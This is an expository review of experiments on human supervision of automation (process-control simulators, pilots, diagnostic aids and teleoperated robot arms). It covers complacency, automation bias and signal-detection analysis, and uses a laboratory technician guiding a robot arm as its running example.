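In these averages, each step towards full automation improved routine control but lengthened the time out of range after a fault. Under manual control, the minute after a fault was no worse than an ordinary minute, while under full automation it was about 80 times worse. Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped that adaptable automation would avoid this trade-off. It came close to full automation in routine work but did worse than the intermediate version after faults.

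Whether this makes the intermediate version best depends on how often faults occur. If a fault occurs in a fraction p of minutes, automatic control leaves a value out of range for an average of 0.2(1 − p) + 16.7p seconds per minute, compared with 0.8(1 − p) + 11.9p for the adaptable version and 1.8(1 − p) + 7.0p for the intermediate version. Automatic control has the lowest average when faults occur in fewer than about one minute in nine, and the intermediate version has the lowest only when they occur in more than about one minute in six. Few plants have faults that often. However, the calculation assumes that every second out of range is equally harmful. If a long excursion can wreck a reactor and a short one does no harm, full automation looks worse than these averages suggest.

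The experiment doesn't separate noticing a fault from dealing with it. When a value left its range, a visual alarm highlighted it and the scoring clock started. A participant who saw the flow dropping early could correct it before then and score zero, while one who missed it was timed on how quickly they responded to the alarm. A high score could therefore mean that a participant failed to spot a silent fault or that they reacted slowly to a visible alarm.

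The versions also differed in ways other than who did the work. The intermediate version's prompts warned participants early when a value began to drift, which could have helped them with faults regardless of how involved they were. In the automatic version, participants had to switch the faulty pump to manual before they could adjust it, and this extra step caused part of the delay. Le Blanc and colleagues report averages without significance tests, and participants varied widely, from an average of 2 seconds out of range after a fault for the best to 35 seconds for the worst.

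### A wrong weapon that nothing announced

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, compared partial with full automation and included a clear example of a silent error. Twelve pilots, with flying experience ranging from just under 100 to 5,500 hours (1,183 on average), flew a simulator. They had to follow a path, respond when any of nine lights and gauges left its normal state, and fire at targets on the ground. Each target was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and pilots had to use the weapon that matched its shape.

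The experiment automated only the targeting. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and selected a weapon, and the pilot decided whether to release it. Under full automation, the computer also fired the weapon. Each automated trial had six targets, and the computer selected the wrong weapon for the last one.

Nearly all the pilots noticed the error. But before the fully automated trial, Hancock told them he would ask afterwards how many targets the system had destroyed correctly. This gave them a reason to check every shot, and they had only six to remember. The result shows that experienced pilots can catch a visible error when they know somebody will ask about it. It is weak evidence of what they would do on an ordinary flight, and because almost everyone did well, it cannot show which level of automation is better for error detection.

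The level of automation did affect the pilots' other work. They took an average of 3.28 seconds to respond to lights and gauges under partial automation and 3.81 seconds under full automation. Hancock attributes the difference to pilots having to keep watching the target area under full automation in case the computer fired wrongly. Under partial automation, nothing happened without their consent, so they could look elsewhere. For the technician, this would be an argument for software that waits for her approval, because she could safely look away from the arm, even if the software did not make her read the label more carefully.

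Hancock also reports that pilots followed the flight path best under full automation, next best under partial automation and worst under manual control. However, the average tracking errors he prints are 1.19 under manual control and 1.37 with automation, which would mean that automation made tracking worse. Either the ranking or the averages must be wrong, but he states in both the graph's caption and the discussion that automation helped.

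He concludes that pilots should keep control over the final release of weapons. The gauge result supports this, but the tracking result, as he describes it, favours full automation. He concedes that it is hard to say how much tracking error a faster response is worth. The pilot's responsibility for the decision may be a better reason to leave it with the pilot than any difference in response time.

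### Awareness and workload

In the box task, awareness did not fall steadily from manual control to full automation, as would be expected if people lose awareness when the machine takes over. Endsley and Kaber found no significant differences between levels in how well students perceived the boxes or foresaw what would happen next. Students had a better understanding of which boxes mattered most and how far along they were at Blended Decision Making, Automated Decision Making, Supervisory Control and Full Automation than at the other levels. At these four levels the computer selects options or shares in selecting them. Kaber and Endsley thought that students who had to generate and select options themselves had less time to look at the boxes.

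Under Automated Decision Making, students thus had a good understanding but recovered slowly. This complicates the link that Endsley and Kiris found between awareness and decision time. A student may know which boxes matter while the computer works and still be slow to take over, for example because she is thinking about the queue.

Participants in the Idaho study answered almost every awareness question correctly, so the questions could reveal little difference between the versions. They averaged 5.81 out of 6 with the manual version and 5.73 with the automatic one when asked about events in the last three minutes. They scored lowest with the manual version when asked which values were currently out of range, averaging 6.83 out of 7 against about 6.94 with the others. Le Blanc and colleagues note that the second question is easier when the plant is stable, because the answer is usually "none".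 They still conclude that awareness was poorer with more automation, but a gap of 0.08 points on one question is weak support for that.

Workload results vary even more. In the box task, students reported lower workload when the computer selected the options. In the 2004 study, the level of automation affected workload little, and less than how long the automation was on. The Idaho participants rated the manual version as the most demanding on the NASA-TLX, followed by the intermediate, adaptable and automatic versions. Hancock had expected pilots to find full automation more stressful than partial automation, since they were responsible for shots they did not control, but their ratings showed no difference. He suspects that the trials were too short, and that comparing four-minute manual trials with six-minute automated ones may have hidden a difference.

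Other studies found that automation increased workload. Endsley's slides cite work by Wiener in which pilots said that automation left their workload the same or raised it in critical phases of flight. They also cite experiments in which switching automation on during a busy period added to the workload. These results are compatible with the Idaho ones, because the Idaho participants rated a whole 20-minute run, much of it uneventful, whereas a pilot who has to reprogram a flight computer during an approach gets extra work when already busy.

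### Small samples and short sessions

A small experiment can detect a large difference, especially when each person tries every condition, but it gives only a rough estimate of the size of that difference. Hancock's result for the gauges was statistically significant, with a mean difference of 0.53 seconds and t(11) = 2.275. This implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 1.04 seconds, so the benefit of partial automation could be anywhere from almost zero to about one second.

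A small sample is weak evidence that something does not happen. If pilots miss a wrong weapon 20 per cent of the time, all twelve pilots in a group would still catch it with probability 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent. A perfect score from twelve pilots, each tested on one error, therefore doesn't rule out a miss rate that would be alarming in service.

Short sessions also need frequent failures so that researchers can observe them. The students in the box task had three failures in ten minutes, the Idaho participants had two faults in twenty minutes, and the pilots saw one wrong weapon in six. People who see failures this often have good reason to stay alert. If complacency grows over months of correct automation, these experiments will underestimate it.

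These experiments also can't test the loss of manual skill, which Kaber and Endsley list among the consequences of being out of the loop, because a ten-minute trial is too short for anyone to forget how to eliminate boxes. The slow recoveries in these trials must have a cause that acts faster, such as attention to the wrong part of the task. Skill loss could slow recovery further in a real plant, but these experiments provide no evidence either way.

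Practice can also affect the results. The Idaho participants averaged 15.1 seconds out of range after a fault on their first day of scored sessions and 8.1 seconds on their fourth. This 7-second improvement was larger than the gap between the manual and adaptable versions, even though the participants had already had a day of training before the scored sessions. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, 101 psychology students spent only an hour each on a similar task and showed no difference between intermediate and adaptable automation. Le Blanc and colleagues thought the students may have been too inexperienced for a difference to appear, and recommended repeating the work with real operators in a full-scale control room simulator.

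Hancock's pilots varied less in performance between levels of automation than undergraduates did in earlier studies. He suggests that some of what researchers believe about automation may come from temporary effects in people who are new to the task. His experiment is limited evidence for this, because its two automated conditions differed only in who released the weapon, and such a small change could have had little effect on students too.

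## Noticing errors that nothing announces

Most laboratory comparisons of automation levels measured how people coped after they were handed control or an alarm lit up. The technician gets no such signal when her software picks bottle 15 instead of bottle 14.

Her attention may well be elsewhere at that moment. The software frees her for other work, such as writing up the previous sample, and is often used for that reason. If she looks up after the gripper has closed, she sees an arm holding a bottle, as she would after a correct grasp.

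Suppose the operator looks in time, but the picture is blurred and the label could read 14 or 15. On her first day she might have stopped the arm. After hundreds of correct grasps, she has good reason to think the label reads 14, so she lets the arm continue. The rarer errors are, the more evidence she needs to believe she is seeing one.

She also knows less about the choice than if she had made it, because she can approve it without finding and reading the label. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier that fits this explanation. Thirty maritime students diagnosed disturbances with one of two aids. One required them to enter values from the affected subsystems, and the other diagnosed the problem automatically. Both gave the same advice, yet students took more incorrect actions with the fully automatic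 aid. When the students later worked without an aid, those who had entered the values approached problems in a more structured way.

### How rare errors raise the threshold

Signal detection theory can quantify the effect of rarity. Suppose a number x represents how wrong each grasp looks to the technician. For correct grasps, x follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For wrong grasps, the curve has the same standard deviation but a higher average. The distance between the two averages is her sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"). If d′ is 0, wrong grasps look just like correct ones to her. If d′ is 2, they usually look worse, but the curves still overlap.

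Her criterion, c, is the value of x above which she stops the arm. A sharper camera would increase d′. A warning from her supervisor might lower only c, in which case she would catch more errors but also stop more correct grasps.

The likelihood ratio expresses how strongly an impression points to an error. It compares how likely the impression is after a wrong grasp with how likely it is after a correct one. For these two curves it equals

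L(x) = exp(d′x − d′²/2)

If d′ = 2 and only one grasp in 100 is wrong, an impression of x = 2 means the chance that the grasp is wrong is only about 7 per cent. Such an impression is about 7.4 times as likely after a wrong grasp as after a correct one, which sounds like a good reason to stop the arm, but the odds against an error were 99 to 1 before she looked.

An ideal observer keeps the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. To do so, the observer stops the arm only when L(x) is greater than

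β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the share of grasps that are wrong. This is the same as using the criterion

c = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

The hit rate is then Φ(d′ − c) and the false alarm rate is Φ(−c), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If 10 per cent of grasps are wrong and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, β is 0.9/0.1 = 9. With d′ = 2, the criterion is 1 + 2.197/2 = 2.10, and the hit rate is Φ(−0.10), or 46 per cent. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

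| Outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | β | Criterion c | Errors caught | Correct outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 | 1.98 | 1.34 | about 75% | 9% |

When errors are rare and do little harm, even an observer who makes the best possible use of the evidence misses nine in ten. If 10 of 1,000 grasps were wrong, this ideal observer would reduce the total of misses and false alarms only from 10 to about 9.5. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal observer catches seven or eight of the ten errors but also makes about 89 needless stops.

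This calculation can distinguish rational inattention from complacency, which a low hit rate alone can't do. A technician who catches 10 per cent of rare errors may be checking as much as is worthwhile if a wrong bottle only means a second trip to the rack. If a wrong bottle could poison someone, the same hit rate is evidence of complacency.

The calculation can also be run backwards, to infer from a person's decisions how bad she treats each kind of error as being. The technician who saw 10 wrong grasps in 200 caught 70 per cent of them and stopped 10 per cent of the correct ones. Her d′ is 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81, and her criterion corresponds to a β of about 2. Since correct grasps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, she is behaving as if a miss were roughly ten times as bad as a false alarm. If it is really 50 times as bad, she stops too few grasps. An ideal observer with the same d′ would catch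 about 92 per cent of the errors but would also stop 36 per cent of the correct grasps, which her employer might not accept.

The example treats d′ as fixed, but a technician who doesn't read the label has a d′ close to 0, whatever her criterion. Complacency can therefore mean looking too little as well as being too reluctant to call an error. The ideal observer also knows p, which a real operator has to learn. Someone who has seen 50 correct grasps and no wrong ones cannot tell whether the software fails once in 100 grasps or once in 10,000.

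### People in control and people watching

A designer worried about silent errors might keep the human at the controls. In *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, Ephrath and Young (1981) asked whether the human in an aircraft should operate the controls in response to the instruments or supervise an automatic controller. Their earlier experiments had produced conflicting results. Young found that people who watched someone else control a system took two to five times as long to detect a change in its behaviour as people who controlled it themselves. Ephrath found that people in a simulated landing missed fewer failures, and noticed them sooner, when an autopilot controlled the part that failed.

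Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tried to find out why. Five students on a basic flying course had to keep a cursor on a moving target on a small screen. In some trials they steered with a joystick. In others they watched an autopilot, which the researchers had adjusted to follow the target about as well as each student did. At random moments, the cursor began to respond differently. The stick had mostly set the cursor's speed, but now it mostly set the acceleration, so the cursor tended to keep moving when the stick returned to the centre.

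The computer introduced the change without any message, and only while the cursor was close to the target, to avoid an obvious jump. The students pressed a trigger when they noticed the change. If they did not respond within six seconds, the computer restored the normal behaviour and counted a miss.

All five students responded faster when steering but noticed fewer of the changes, on average 48 per cent compared with 69 per cent when watching. Their false alarm rates were similar, at about 12 and 14 per cent. Wickens and Kessel used a measure of accuracy that combines hits and false alarms, and described steering as only slightly less accurate than watching. They considered detection generally better under manual control because it was faster. That judgement makes sense for an aircraft that will go out of control within seconds. A technician trying to notice the wrong bottle would probably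 prefer the higher hit rate and accept a slower response.

The students also did a second task, keeping an unstable marker centred with the other hand. Dividing their attention made detection worse in both roles. With the harder version of this task, average hit rates fell to 35 per cent when they steered and 52 per cent when they watched.

Wickens and Kessel argued that to recognise a failure, a person needs an idea of how the system normally behaves and information about how it is behaving now. Someone who steers has a more exact idea of normal behaviour because they can compare each movement of the stick with the response. They also have more information about current behaviour, because they see the screen and feel their own hand working differently after a change.

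A skilled operator who adapts quickly to a fault may hide it from herself. If the technician's arm starts to pull to the left and she corrects it without thinking, the picture on her screen looks normal. The only remaining sign is the extra pressure of her hand, and people tend to rely on their eyes when sight and touch disagree. Wickens and Kessel mention earlier reports of people who adjusted to a change without ever noticing it. Bainbridge had a similar worry about automatic controllers, which can conceal a fault by compensating for it.

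In later experiments, which Gawron reviews, Kessel and Wickens found that people in control were more accurate as well as faster at detection than people who were watching. They found less support for the explanation based on touch. Removing the joystick's resistance made no difference, although they had expected it to impair detection by giving the hand less to feel. Adding mental arithmetic as a second task impaired detection by people who were watching, while adding a second steering task impaired detection by people in control.

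Experienced pilots gave a different result. Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulator with no outside view while an autopilot controlled both, one or neither of two axes (side to side and up and down). The pilots missed failures only on an axis they were controlling by hand, and they also took longer to notice failures there.

Accounts of the workload in these landings conflict. Wickens and Kessel report that Ephrath attributed the missed failures largely to the extra work of manual control, but Gawron writes that workload rose dramatically as the autopilot did more. Her account is hard to reconcile with the explanation she finds most plausible, which is William Rouse's. He suggested that controlling a system helps a person detect failures if it provides cues that bear directly on the failure and leaves enough capacity to use them, and that otherwise it only adds work.

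Rouse proposed this after the results were known, but it is useful for thinking about the robot arm. Steering the arm by hand would help the technician notice a worn joint, because she would feel the arm respond differently. It would not help her notice a misread label unless steering required her to read the label, and the effort of steering might leave her less time to read it.

How visible an error is can matter as much as who is in control. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, also in Gawron's review, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft off course. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice that the autopilot had stopped working and 7.2 seconds to notice that it was steering off course. An autopilot that stops working may leave the aircraft on the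 same path for a while, so there is little to see. In a test of 24 pilots by Beringer and Harris, the pilots responded to a sudden roll within 5 seconds, but some took more than four minutes to respond to an instrument that slowly drifted from the true value.

### Steady reliability and other work

In the 1990s, researchers began to study how an automated system's record affects how closely people watch it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation of constant reliability with automation of varying reliability. After about 20 minutes, people detected substantially fewer failures when reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied.

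The second result shows that people could see the failures when they had nothing else to do. They missed them because they were attending to other tasks, and constant reliability seems to have made it easier to leave the automation unchecked. The researchers called this automation-induced complacency and considered their findings the first empirical evidence that it affects performance. Mackworth studied a different problem, in which people with a single dull task gradually stop noticing things. Here, detection suffered only when people had a competing task.

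Gawron also describes a later summary by Parasuraman and others. People steered and managed fuel by hand while either looking after an engine themselves or monitoring a system that did so. They detected 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they looked after the engine themselves and less than 40 per cent when they monitored the system. Pilots who monitored the system detected less than 60 per cent, despite their flying experience.

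In another experiment, people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. An ideal observer would show the same pattern, so it isn't proof of complacency. To decide whether people checked too little, researchers would need to know how serious each miss was and how much worse people would have done on their other tasks if they had checked more.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki proposed dealing with this problem by comparing what people look at with what an ideal operator would look at. Researchers later used this method in experiments on decision aids. They worked out in advance which readings someone would need to verify each recommendation, then recorded which of those readings each participant opened.

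### Wrong advice

A decision aid recommends a diagnosis or an action and leaves the person to decide whether to accept it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias for mistakes people make because such an aid is present. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the aid gave no warning. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice. Approving bottle 15 because the software proposed it would be a commission error.

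*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, a 2012 paper by Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch, discusses two earlier studies that compared the effects of wrong advice at different stages. In the first, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One version showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and the other also displayed recommended actions. Accurate advice improved pilots' decisions in both versions. With inaccurate advice, they did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The version with recommendations did more harm when it was wrong.

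Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a military command task to compare an aid that organised information with three that helped to choose an action. All four improved performance when accurate and worsened it when inaccurate. Performance fell most with an aid that named a single best decision.

These results suggest that advice about what to do is more dangerous than advice about what is happening. A possible reason is that a pilot given a diagnosis still has to work out what to do, which is another chance to notice that something doesn't fit. A recommendation lets the pilot skip that step.

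Manzey and colleagues tested the idea with 56 engineering students, who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. One group of 14 worked by hand. Another had an aid that diagnosed the fault, a third had an aid that also listed the necessary actions, and the last had an aid that carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. The students had several hours of training, and the researchers explicitly warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it.

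The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly. On the next fault, it gave a wrong diagnosis. The alarm announced that something had broken, but nothing announced that the diagnosis was wrong. This is how many students accepted it:

| Group | Students who ordered the wrong repair |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, recommended actions and execution after approval | 5 of 14 |

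Students with an aid were therefore about six times as likely to get this fault wrong as students without one. The amount of automation made no significant difference, but groups of 14 are too small to rule out an effect, since a result of 7 in 14 is compatible with a true rate between about 23 and 77 per cent. Another possible explanation is that all three aids gave the same wrong diagnosis, which the more automated ones built on. But the icing aids did this too, so the small groups may better explain why the results differed.

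Despite its errors, the aid helped students identify almost 100 per cent of the other faults correctly, compared with 91 per cent for students working by hand. If people continued to accept 43 per cent of wrong diagnoses, the aid would improve overall accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about one time in five. That is a reason to keep an aid that is usually right, unless the faults it gets wrong are the most harmful.

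Later in the same experiment, the students had to work without the aid. They knew it was gone, and they diagnosed faults as accurately as before they had used it. By contrast, the aid misled more than four students in ten when it was present but wrong. Only the group whose aid had carried out the repairs had trouble with manual control. These students kept the oxygen level slightly less stable than at the start, whereas the other aided groups had improved with practice.

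How a person approves an action may also affect how carefully they check it. The students whose aid carried out repairs after approval took an average of 21 seconds to identify a fault, compared with 28 seconds for the other aided groups, although all of them saw the same diagnosis. For the most complicated faults, the faster group also tended to skip the tests that would have confirmed the diagnosis. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) used a similar task with an aid that acted after a fixed delay unless the operator objected. Their participants spent more time checking the diagnosis than people with a less automated aid. Operators may check less when approving sooner gets the repair done sooner, and more when they have to wait anyway. But the conditions being compared also differed in time pressure and practice, so this is only a possible explanation.

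### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so a failure to check doesn't explain many of these cases. Records of the students' mouse clicks show which readings they opened, because each reading was hidden until the student clicked on it, and then stayed visible for ten seconds.

Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, presumably because they had noticed a mismatch. Students who accepted it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking in the information.

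A second experiment tested this with 88 engineering students. All of them used the aid that carries out repairs after approval, and the simulation stopped as soon as a student had decided whether to accept a wrong diagnosis. The students then had to report what they had looked at and what it had indicated.

Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for following it anyway. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall the readings correctly.

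These numbers support the idea of looking without seeing, but the crucial group contains just four people. The three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow remembered what the wrong diagnosis would have led them to expect. They may have paid too little attention to the number and later remembered what they expected, or the diagnosis may have influenced how they read it. A questionnaire given after the decision can't easily distinguish these possibilities.

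A record that someone opened the evidence does not show that they used it. The technician could zoom in on every label before pressing "yes", and her employer's log would record that she had checked every one. Her sensitivity to errors (d′ in signal detection theory) would still be close to 0 on the grasps where she wasn't paying attention. Making her zoom in more often would not help, though requiring her to type the number on the label might.

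### Training with failures

All the students in these experiments had heard that the aid could fail, and many still accepted its mistakes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) examined whether experiencing failures in training works better than hearing about them. The study used an earlier version of the life-support simulation, with an aid that sounded an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault.

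The data came from 23 engineering students. For about half of them, the aid failed to sound the alarm for two of the ten faults that occurred in training, and the experimenter made sure they found out. For the others, the aid worked perfectly in training. Both groups received the same warning that it might fail. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. It missed another fault later, and at the end it gave a wrong diagnosis.

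| Error in the test | Trained with missed alarms | Warned only |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first unreported fault | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second unreported fault | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% in both groups | About 74% in both groups |

Training with missed alarms thus greatly reduced omission errors at the first unreported fault. Students trained this way also checked more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14 for the others. By the second unreported fault, the warned students had almost caught up. They had apparently learned from missing a fault during the test what the others had learned in training. It is safer to learn this in training, because the first unreported fault in a real plant may destroy the plant.

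The training did not reduce commission errors. Both groups checked only about 60 per cent of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, and nearly three-quarters of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Those who rejected it had checked 89 per cent of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who accepted it.

An earlier study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, found the reverse. Students who encountered wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system any more often while the aid was silent. They seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, even though both belonged to the same device. This is reasonable, since a faulty alarm need not mean that the diagnoses are bad, so training has to include failures of each function that an operator needs to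 check.

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, encountering one wrong diagnosis made students less likely to accept a later one. Half of the 88 students encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. In between, the students who had encountered the early error also checked more of the necessary readings (97 per cent compared with 92 per cent), without taking significantly longer.

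A long run of correct diagnoses did not make students more careless. Among those who had not seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The difference was not significant, but growing complacency would be expected to raise the number, not lower it. Students' trust in the aid grew over this period. Trust also largely recovered among those who had seen an early failure, yet they kept checking as thoroughly as before. Reported trust is therefore a poor guide to how carefully people check.

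Both training experiments report how often students accepted wrong advice but not how often they rejected correct advice. If training only lowered the students' criterion for judging advice wrong, needless stops would offset some of the benefit. More thorough checking should increase their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell wrong advice from correct advice. Trained students opened a larger share of the readings, which suggests that more thorough checking was at least part of the effect.

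The early failure affected checking for at least the two hours of the session. An operator may have to wait months for the next error, and could reasonably conclude in the meantime that the automation had improved. An employer could counter this by planting errors in the normal work. If planted errors raised the share of wrong outputs from 1 to 10 per cent, the ideal observer with a d′ of 2 and equal costs would catch 46 per cent of errors instead of 10. The operator would catch more of the real errors only if they looked like the planted ones, and would also stop more correct outputs, with the ideal observer's false alarm rate rising from 0.05 to 1.8 per cent.

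## Teleoperation experiments

In the icing experiment, pilots followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. A remote operator usually has fewer cues. The technician can't feel a bottle slip or hear the motor strain, and she sees only what the camera shows. The picture can also confuse her. If the camera faces the arm, pushing the stick left moves the arm right on the screen.

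These conditions make automation attractive, but they also make it harder to check. The technician can't catch a misread label if it is on the far side of the bottle. Delay can also prevent her from correcting an error in time. Suppose the picture takes half a second to arrive, she takes half a second to react, and her command takes another half second to reach the arm. An arm moving at 10 cm per second then travels 15 cm between going wrong and stopping.

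### Blending two commands

The simplest way for the technician and the software to steer at the same time is to average their commands:

command = a × human + (1 − a) × machine

The weight a ranges from 0, where the software steers alone, to 1, where the operator has manual control.

Suppose bottle 14 is at 0 cm on the rack and bottle 15 is at 6 cm. The operator wants bottle 14, but the software has misread a label and aims for bottle 15. Each commands a sideways speed proportional to the arm's distance from their own goal. The arm comes to rest at the weighted average of the two goals, (1 − a) × 6 cm from bottle 14. If the gripper can pick up any bottle within 2 cm of its centre, the result depends on a as follows.

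| Weight on the human, a | Where the gripper stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.8 cm from bottle 14 | It takes bottle 14, slightly off centre |
| 0.5 | 3 cm from each bottle | It closes on empty space |
| 0.3 | 1.8 cm from bottle 15 | It takes bottle 15, slightly off centre |

The software misreads the label in all three cases. With a = 0.5, the grasp fails, which reveals the mistake. With a = 0.7, the technician gets the right bottle and may never learn of the mistake. With a = 0.3, she gets the wrong bottle in what looks like a normal grasp. In this example, she can see the mistake in the picture only if a is between one third and two thirds.

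The technician can also push harder. To hold the gripper over bottle 14, she has to steer as if her target were (1 − a)/a × 6 cm to the other side of it. When a = 0.7, that is about 2.6 cm, and she might make such a small correction without thinking, as she would for a crooked camera. When a = 0.3, it is 14 cm, which is hard to overlook, but she would also have trouble making the correction before the gripper closes. Giving the software more weight therefore makes a disagreement easier to notice but harder for her to override.

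Disagreement may also appear late, because from 30 cm away the directions to the two bottles differ by only about 11 degrees, so the early part of the movement looks right for either one. A driver who shares a steering wheel with a machine can feel a disagreement as a force, but with an ordinary joystick the technician can only notice that the picture doesn't match what her hand is doing.

Blending exposes the mistake only if the operator has chosen a bottle herself. If she rests her hand on the stick without moving it, her command is zero, and the arm goes to bottle 15 for any a below 1. At a = 0.7, it takes about three times as long as under full automation. Shared control therefore doesn't protect against complacency if the arm can complete a grasp without the operator's input.

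A designer could make the software's weight increase with its confidence. This would help when the software is right or unsure. But if it is confidently wrong, its weight would be highest when the technician most needs to overrule it.

### A space arm with the wrong coordinates

Few teleoperation experiments blend commands in this way. More often, researchers compare different ways of dividing the work between human and machine, and how they stage failures determines what they can learn. Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) had ten students handle plutonium containers with a simulated arm at five levels of automation. A pop-up message announced each failure, so the experiment could test how students reacted and recovered, but not whether they would have noticed the failure unaided.

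Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) came closer to testing a silent error. Thirty-six people played the part of a payload specialist, who moves equipment in space with a robotic arm, a job that takes astronauts a lot of training. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes the simulation as a simplified version of a NASA training task. Participants had to combine three camera views to work out where the arm was, and could move it in six ways.

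In one version, participants steered by hand. In another, they steered by hand with an orange line showing the recommended path and how far they had strayed from it. In the most automated version, an autopilot followed the line. This comparison concerns the stage of automation, because the line helps analyse the situation, while the autopilot also chooses and carries out the movement.

Participants practised for several hours with perfect automation and then completed six trials without a failure. On the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, and the recommended path led into a table. Participants who worked by hand also received wrong coordinates, which makes the comparison fairer. According to Wickens, the warning that should have sounded near an obstacle failed too, so participants apparently had no warning of the problem. Li and colleagues instead describe scenarios in which either the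 path automation or the hazard automation failed. If only the path automation failed, the hazard warning would have alerted participants before the arm hit the table.

More automation improved speed and accuracy and reduced workload while it worked, but it did severe harm when it failed. Wickens measured the harm by how often the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone. The orange line improved routine work and did little harm when it was wrong. The autopilot helped more with routine work, but its errors did much more harm. Li and colleagues recommended a medium stage of automation for this reason.

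A collision could mean that the participant didn't notice the wrong path, or noticed it but failed to steer away. Participants using the autopilot had to notice the error and then take over a moving arm, while those following the line already had control of the arm. Li and colleagues allow for both explanations when they warn of failures that "go unnoticed or become difficult to recover from".

Wickens attributes the cost to poor monitoring. His evidence is a computer model of where operators look. In the model, people look more often at a part of the display if it stands out, if they expect something to happen there, or if it matters to their task, and less often if moving their eyes there takes more effort. Operators have little reason to expect a problem from an autopilot that has always been right, so they seldom check its path. *Validating a Model of Automation Supporting the Robotic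 Arm Controller* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2013) reports that predictions based on this model matched how participants responded to the failures.

This supports the monitoring explanation but doesn't rule out slow takeover, which would also do the most harm with the autopilot. A cleaner test would stop the simulation when a participant first objected to the path, as Manzey and colleagues did with their diagnostic aid, and count how many had noticed the error.

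The experiment also didn't test whether a better view would have helped. Wickens describes one that did, using 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. A decision aid gave them correct advice for several blocks of trials, then recommended a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft into the path of another. The usual radar screen has no vertical view, so controllers could not easily see the conflict. Half of them had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side, which greatly reduced the harm from the first wrong recommendation. Similarly, a second camera pointed at the labels would give the technician a better view without changing the level of automation.

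### Supervising a sorting robot

In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li, 2023), thirteen people, most of them experienced video game players, moved a real robot arm with a hand-held virtual reality controller and watched it through two cameras. They had to pick up three coloured objects in a set order and place each in the box of the same colour, which took six actions.

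Under manual control, the participant did everything. Under what Lin and colleagues call shared control, the participant moved the arm to within 5 cm of an object or box, and the robot then performed the precise grasp or placement. An eye tracker identified the target from the participant's gaze, and the participant pressed a button to approve the action. This is traded control in Sheridan and Verplank's sense, because the person and the robot handled different subtasks in turn. Under supervisory control, the robot moved, grasped and placed the objects, and the participant confirmed or corrected its choices.

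At first the autonomy made no errors. These are the average results:

| Measure | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Distance the gripper travelled | 4.5 m | 3.1 m | 1.9 m |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Visual engagement | 71% | 63% | 48% |
| Physical engagement | 76% | 82% | 19% |

Visual engagement is the share of the task that participants spent looking at the targets or the smaller camera picture. Lin and colleagues estimated physical engagement from arm position, on the assumption that people with relaxed arms are less ready to take control. Physical engagement dropped much more steeply than visual engagement, and participants were at least as physically active under shared control as under manual control.

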